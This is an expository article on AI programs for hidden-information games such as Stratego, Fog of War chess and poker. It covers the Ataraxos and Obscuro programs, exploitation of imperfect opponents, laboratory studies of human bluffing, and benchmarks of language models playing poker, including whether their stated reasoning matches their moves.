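Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch national titles, and has been ranked first for over 600 weeks. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks and lost 15, won 1 and drew 4. Counting each draw as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85 percent. If the two sides were equally strong and the games independent, a result this one-sided in the program's favour would have a probability of about 0.00026. The games were not really independent, since Niemeijer could change his approach from one to the next.

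He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He also knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and return to it. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the games, the former world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the program. The program may still have a weakness that Niemeijer, the only opponent in these twenty games, did not find.

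At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos played 40 demonstration games against attendees and won 38. Players noticed that its pieces were hard to identify from how they moved. It used some bluffs less often than people do, but played others that people consider too risky. It surrounded its Flag with Bombs in only about two thirds of its set-ups.

Sokota and colleagues trained a second version for Barrage Stratego, in which each side has only eight pieces. The belief network was not ready when the matches began, so the move network played the first three series without search.

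| Opponent and world ranking | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, 4th | no | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot, 3rd | no | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer, 1st | no | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer, 1st | yes | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

The program scored higher against Niemeijer when it used search, even though he had already played 50 games against the same set-up network. Each series had 50 games, so chance could account for much of the difference.

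Training the full Stratego version of Ataraxos took 16 H100 graphics processors for a week and four more for four days, which cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Part of the saving came from a faster simulator, and part from needing far fewer games, about 160 million compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion. The two programs never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

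### Many updates instead of one

Ataraxos makes only one update per move, however much time it has. Extra rollouts make that update more accurate but cannot improve the strategy beyond what one update allows. In August 2026, Kubicek and colleagues described programs that continue training during the game. Each program samples positions that fit the game so far, plays them out, updates its networks from the results and repeats this until time runs out. It restores the original networks after each game, because what it learned in one part of the game had made it play worse in others.

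One version samples from a fixed belief about the opponent's past play. Another gives the opponent the option to quit, as in the resolving gadget. Earlier programs had to construct the whole gadget game, but here a small temporary network learns when the opponent should quit, so the program never has to list the possible positions. The belief network also keeps learning so that its samples match the changing strategy.

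With a fixed belief, repeated updates could lead the matcher in the coin game to a strategy such as always choosing heads. A penalty for departing from a fixed reference strategy limits this. Let ε be the combined exploitability of both players' reference strategies, M the largest payoff in absolute value and η the weight of the penalty. If the program solves the whole game with this penalty, the combined exploitability of the new strategies is at most

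ε + M √(4ε/η).

If the reference strategies are an equilibrium, ε is 0 and the program cannot make them worse. Otherwise the bound can be loose. With M = 1 and η = 0.2, the bound is about 0.46 when ε = 0.01 and 0.045 when ε = 0.0001.

If a program solves only part of the game from a fixed belief, the bound applies only to that part. The loss in the full game can exceed the bound if the opponent plays differently earlier on. The one-update method has a similar bound, which depends on the size of the update, and it too can raise exploitability in the worst case.

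Kubicek and colleagues tested the methods in Battleship, where players hide ships on a grid and take turns firing at squares. Their programs, which trained further during play, won over 80 percent of games against an opponent that did not. The opponent had the same additional computing time but spent it on training from the start of the game. It also came from a separate training run, so the programs could not simply exploit information about their own strategy.

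The one-update method brought only a small gain in Battleship. Kubicek and colleagues tested it on their own networks and did not include Stratego in their experiments, so the result does not show that Ataraxos would improve as much with longer training.

Every method improved weak strategies in games small enough to measure exploitability exactly. The gadget version improved them the most, but it made the strongest strategies slightly worse in Leduc poker and in Goofspiel, a bidding game. Kubicek and colleagues suspect that the program had too little time to reach an equilibrium and that errors in its samples and estimates added up.

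### Two routes compared

Ataraxos and Zhang and Sandholm's Obscuro both reached superhuman play. Obscuro works out the opponent's knowledge again before each move, while Ataraxos learns in advance how players with limited knowledge behave.

| | Obscuro | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | a full list, from which it samples | samples from a belief network |
| Opponent's replies | computed for a small game before each move | learned from self-play |
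| Evaluation | a chess engine that sees the whole board | a network that sees only what a player could know |
| What the search can change | both sides' strategies for several moves ahead | the probabilities of the current move |
| Preparation | uses an existing chess engine | under $8,000 of training |
| Hardware during play | a six-core desktop computer | one H100, for about 1.3 seconds per move |

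Obscuro can find bluffs without being taught them, but it needs a list of possible positions short enough to store and a good evaluation function from an outside source. Ataraxos needs neither, and nobody has to choose which higher orders of knowledge it should ignore. However, it needs a simulator fast enough for millions of training games, and opponents whose play can be predicted reasonably well from self-play.

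Neither Obscuro nor Ataraxos has a worst-case guarantee in the game it plays. The proof that Obscuro's search finds an equilibrium applies only when the search covers the whole game. Ataraxos's search would match one learning update if it had unlimited rollouts and exact beliefs, but even then the update might not reduce exploitability. The main evidence of both programs' strength is their results against people and other programs.

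Ataraxos and Obscuro play different games, so their results do not show which approach is better. Ataraxos's method might work in Fog of War chess, but Sokota and colleagues did not test it there. They suggest borrowing ideas from knowledge-limited subgame solving, Obscuro's method, so that their search could keep improving a strategy when it has more time.

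## Playing against imperfect opponents: people and language models

Obscuro and Ataraxos both aim for equilibrium play and don't adapt to particular opponents. A player who wants to adapt has to learn the opponent's habits as well as their hidden pieces or cards. Mistakes about habits also cause mistakes about cards, as the earlier three-card poker example showed. The hidden cards change with every deal, and the betting so far limits what they can be. A habit, such as bluffing too rarely, can last across games, but a player needs many examples to detect it.

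In the endgame with a $2 pot and a $2 bet, Player 2 learns only slowly how often an opponent bluffs. An equilibrium opponent bluffs with a third of their bets, so 30 called bets will usually include between 5 and 15 bluffs. If the opponent bluffs with only a fifth of their bets, the usual range is 2 to 10, so 30 calls may not be enough to tell the two apart. Gathering this evidence also costs money, because Player 2 sees the card only after calling. Against the less frequent bluffer, each call costs an average of 80 cents more than folding.

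### When the best move depends on the opponent

An equilibrium strategy secures its value against any opponent, but it does not take full advantage of the opponent's mistakes. If Player 1 never bluffs in this endgame and has a winning card one time in four, a Player 2 who calls half the bets wins an average of 25 cents per hand, while one who folds to every bet wins an average of 50 cents.

Zhang and Sandholm give an example from one of Obscuro's games against itself. White is slightly behind in material, and they assume White knows where every piece is. White captures on e6 with a rook, and the black king takes the rook. White's bishop can then attack the king from c4 or h3. White picks either square with equal probability and Black has to guess which, so White wins immediately half the time. If the attack fails, White is three points of material behind.

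Whether White should make the sacrifice depends on the result White could expect without it. In the table, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The first two columns of numbers are invented for illustration.

| Opponent | Score from playing on quietly | Score after a failed attack | Score from the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0.35 | 0 | 0.50 |
| weak | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The sacrifice scores at least 1/2 against anyone, which makes it attractive to a player who expects to lose a quiet endgame. Against a weak opponent, White would probably win the quiet endgame anyway, so the sacrifice is a needless risk.

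Obscuro occasionally takes a similar risk in the opening by leaving its king open to White's queen. A beginner who happens to play the right two moves can then beat it. Zhang and Sandholm chose not to model the opponent and accept that a program designed to exploit weak players might do better against them.

### Exploiting the player who adapts

A player who adapts becomes predictable to an opponent who knows how they adapt. Suppose Player 1 stops bluffing in the poker endgame. As long as Player 2 calls half the time, this costs Player 1 nothing, because checking and bluffing are equally good with a losing card. If Player 2 then decides that Player 1 never bluffs and folds to every bet, Player 1 can start bluffing with every losing card and win $1 per hand instead of losing 25 cents. If Player 2 takes ten hands to notice, Player 1 earns $12.50 more over those hands than with equilibrium play.

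Player 2 can limit this danger by changing strategy only part of the way.

| How often Player 2 calls | Player 2's average if Player 1 never bluffs | Player 2's average against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| half the time | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 40% | $0.30 | $0.00 |
| 20% | $0.40 | −$0.50 |
| never | $0.50 | −$1.00 |

Every extra 5 cents that Player 2 earns from an opponent who never bluffs puts 25 cents at risk. In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a way to choose among such compromises, the *restricted Nash response*. The player chooses the strategy with the highest average result, assuming that the opponent follows the suspected habit with probability r and otherwise plays the best reply to the player's own strategy. In this small game, Player 2 should keep calling half the time if r is below 5/6 and always fold if r is above 5/6. In larger games the change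 can be more gradual, because a player can exploit the opponent at some decisions and play safely at others.

No strategy with an equal or better worst case earns more against the suspected habit than the one this method produces. If one did, it would also have a higher average under the player's assumption, so the method would have produced it instead. The player knows the largest possible average loss in advance, even if the opponent was faking the habit.

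Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm's *safe exploitation* is stricter. The player risks only the opponent's gifts, meaning the value the opponent has already given up through mistakes, and so secures at least the equilibrium value on average over the whole match. But not every bad habit produces a gift. A Player 1 who checks a winning card gives up $1 on average against an equilibrium opponent, and Player 2 can risk that amount later. If Player 1's only fault is never bluffing, Player 1 gives up nothing, so Player 2 cannot safely exploit the habit.

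### What people do in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments show people's habits in such games. In *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, Jacquemet and Koessler had dozens of volunteers play three versions of a repeated zero-sum game in which one player had private information. The versions had the same simple structure but differed in how much the informed player should use this information when the game was repeated, which is the question Aumann and Maschler's theory answers.

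In the matching game described earlier, knowing the state is worth 1/4 in a single round, an average of 1/8 per round over two rounds, and nothing in the long run.

The volunteers' results had the same general pattern. Information never had a negative value, and it was worth less in games with more rounds. Its value stayed between the theoretical values for an endless game and for a single round. Jacquemet and Koessler's 2011 working paper reports that the measured value matched the prediction in most cases, while their 2013 article says more cautiously that it did not always match.

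The informed players departed most clearly from the theory when they should have ignored what they knew. They used the information less but could not ignore it completely. Revealing a little information in this way lowers a player's payoff only slightly, which may help explain why the overall results stayed close to the theory. In the two-round matching game, suppose the player chooses the row that suits the true state 60 percent of the time in the first round instead of 50 percent. Even against an opponent who draws the correct inference, the player's average falls only from 0.375 to 0.35.

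People departed further from equilibrium in a poker experiment. In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (Rapoport et al., 1997), 30 pairs of participants played three simple games in which only one player knew the cards. The informed players bluffed less often than they would in equilibrium, and their opponents called more often. The equilibrium prediction, which assumes that players care only about their average winnings, failed for both individuals and the group.

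Bluffing too rarely and calling too often do not cost the same. Suppose that in the $2 endgame Player 1 bluffs with one losing card in twelve instead of one in six, and Player 2 calls 70 percent of bets instead of half. Player 2 then wins an average of 20 cents per hand, compared with 25 cents in equilibrium, but would win 37.5 cents by folding to every bet. Player 2 loses money by calling so often when Player 1 rarely bluffs, while Player 1's infrequent bluffing is a sensible reply to those calls.

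A learning model by Roth and Erev, in which players repeat choices that have worked before, reproduced the general trends in bluffing and calling and the effect of larger stakes. It did so only on the assumption that players learn from the rounds in which they have to make a decision. An opponent who knows that people learn this way could try to teach them a habit by letting it work for a while.

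### Language models playing from their own reasoning

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The models had no specialised poker program and had to work out each decision from their general training. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play, and received a written description of the hand before every decision. Provost and colleagues adjusted the results for luck in the cards and in the players' random choices, which they say gives the same precision as ten times as many unadjusted hands.

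| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| a program that folds whenever it can | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |

Every model lost, and the margins of error are too wide to rank the top three. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands from their usual opponents. Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI over 150,000 hands, so the best language models did about as well as a specialised program from that time.

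Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread its own hand around 2 percent of the time, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse. The models also randomised much less than an equilibrium player would. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so a re-raise revealed that it had a strong hand.

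GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it did not exploit this habit. The table therefore measures only moves that lose against equilibrium play, and the models could lose much more to an opponent who studied them.

Other tests suggest that models can take advantage of opponents that do not play an equilibrium. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight older models in Leduc poker and limit hold'em. In Leduc, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 and 60.5 chips over 100 games from two programs trained by reinforcement learning, but lost 24 to a program using a form of regret minimization. All eight models lost to that program, but GPT-4o and o4-mini lost only 8 chips each. A single game can be worth up to 14 chips, so 100 games are too few to show that these two models were worse than the program.

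### Tournaments and luck

Luck has an even larger effect on tournaments between models. OpenAI's o3 finished first of nine models in a five-day no-limit hold'em event on PokerBattle.ai. According to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*, the event lasted 3,799 hands, fewer than each model played in Provost and colleagues' test. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that most of the models played well but had trouble with bluffing and basic arithmetic.

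Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had 17 models play 20,000 hands at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 came first, but Vals AI calls the results of a 100-hand game "extremely noisy". The model that finished first with one seating order went out early with another. Equilibrium play is also not generally guaranteed to avoid losing at a table of ten, so such a ranking does not measure how close a model is to equilibrium.

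*LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) reports two-player matches of 1,000 hands between six models, 15,000 hands in all. GPT-5.2 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands, almost 30 times the rate of a strong professional. The players had to buy new chips 368 times, which suggests that some of them often bet all their chips on weak hands, and beating such opponents is little evidence of strong play.

The benchmark figures show roughly how much luck matters in a match of this length. After 5,000 hands, GPT-5.3's margin of error was 3 big blinds per 100 hands with the adjustment for luck, which makes the margin about three times smaller. Without the adjustment, it would be about 9, and after only 1,000 hands it would be about 9 × √5, or 20. A difference of 10 big blinds per 100 hands between two models would then be very weak evidence that one plays better.

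One simple way to cancel out most of the luck in the deal is to play each deal twice. In a poker competition run by Softmax, pairs of hands use the same shuffled deck, and the players move half-way round the table for the second hand, so both sides get the same cards.

### Rules, solvers and code

Language models play better when they have help. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) combines them with rules written by experienced poker players. A conventional program classifies the situation by the player's hand, the shared cards and the betting so far. It then selects the relevant advice and rules out most actions. For each type of hand, the rules set a budget for how much betting the hand can support, and each bet uses up part of it. The language model chooses among the remaining actions.

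This system does not consult a solver during play, although its design draws on what human players have learned from solvers. Li and colleagues tested it against GTO Wizard AI for at least 5,000 hands per model, again adjusting the results for luck. The table gives big blinds won per 100 hands.

| Player | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
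| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| no language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The rules cut each model's losses by about half or more. The program in the last row, which took the first action the rules allowed, did as well as GPT-5.5 without the rules. Only GPT-5.5 with the rules clearly did better than this program. The two Claude models also lost less, but those differences are small compared with the margins of error.

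The margins of error are uncertain. Li and colleagues take from the benchmark the result for Claude Opus 4.6 without the rules, but give a margin of 4.4 instead of 8.6. They describe their figures as standard errors, while Provost and colleagues call theirs the standard deviation of the match. The ratio of the two margins suggests that the larger may be a 95 percent interval. All these results come from models available by the spring of 2026, so they may understate what newer models can do.

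In *ToolPoker*, Dai and colleagues go further by training a model to call a solver. The solver returns an equilibrium action along with figures such as the hand's chance of winning, and the model uses them to explain the move. This model played better than one trained to imitate expert reasoning. Imitation improved the explanations, but the moves were still too weak to compete. Most of the playing strength comes from the solver, so the result shows that a model can use a solver but not that it can find an equilibrium by itself.

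A model can also write a program to play poker for it. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues let models improve their programs over five stages, then entered the programs in a tournament with six-player tables. Claude 4 Sonnet's program ranked first. The better programs tended to be balanced or aggressive, and the weaker ones more defensive. The benchmark tests programming as well as strategy, so a model that plays poorly hand by hand might still write a good program.

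### Whether stated beliefs match the moves

Models usually explain their moves, but the explanation may not determine the move. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, the small model Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that a 10 and a 3 were a weak hand and that folding was best, but then raised. Dai and colleagues had another language model score how well the reasoning of five models matched their actions, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages ranged from 1.53 to 1.88. Mismatches were therefore less common than factual errors in the smaller models, whose scores for factual accuracy fell as low as 0.18.

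Reasoning and action can also agree and both be wrong. Joshi (2026) tested this in *Confident at the moment of action*, using a chess variant where a player wins by capturing the one enemy piece that is secretly royal. Players can transfer royal status to another piece without telling the opponent. On every turn, the model had to choose a move and give probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

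Over 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had said were probably royal, and only one of them was. In the first batch of games, its average squared error when capturing was about seven times what it would have been if it had given every enemy piece the same probability. Joshi points out that captures are a biased sample, since a piece the opponent leaves open to capture is less likely to be the royal one. Flash-Lite also did worst in a separate test of how well models judge their own confidence, and four other model configurations showed the same pattern less strongly. The model could still win games in which its beliefs were wrong, so a table of wins and losses would not reveal the problem.

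A model's internal activity may also contain more accurate information than its answers do. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B just before each move. They fitted simple formulas to predict hidden facts from this activity, such as an opponent's card in an enlarged version of Kuhn poker or an opponent's habits in a repeated game with two choices. In four of five tasks, these predictions were more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions.

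In the repeated games, the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities that the model had to infer from past rounds. Playing the best reply to the estimates of these probabilities decoded from the model's activity would have earned more than the model's actual moves in about 95 percent of games. Llama's play achieved only 34 percent of the possible improvement over choosing at random. The prompt told the models to answer with a single letter, and they might have used this information better if they had been allowed to reason in writing first. Adding the decoded estimates to the prompt changed the models' choices but did not consistently improve their results.

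Learning an opponent's habits also requires a record of earlier games. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language models played long sessions of hold'em, and only those with a lasting memory built up models of their opponents and used what they had learned for deception.

The models in Sobotka and colleagues' tests followed Bayes' rule less closely as a game went on, even with the full record in the prompt. The opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to decode from Llama's internal activity, and the middle ones were the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by making a good first impression, changing strategy in the middle of the game and returning to the original behaviour near the end.
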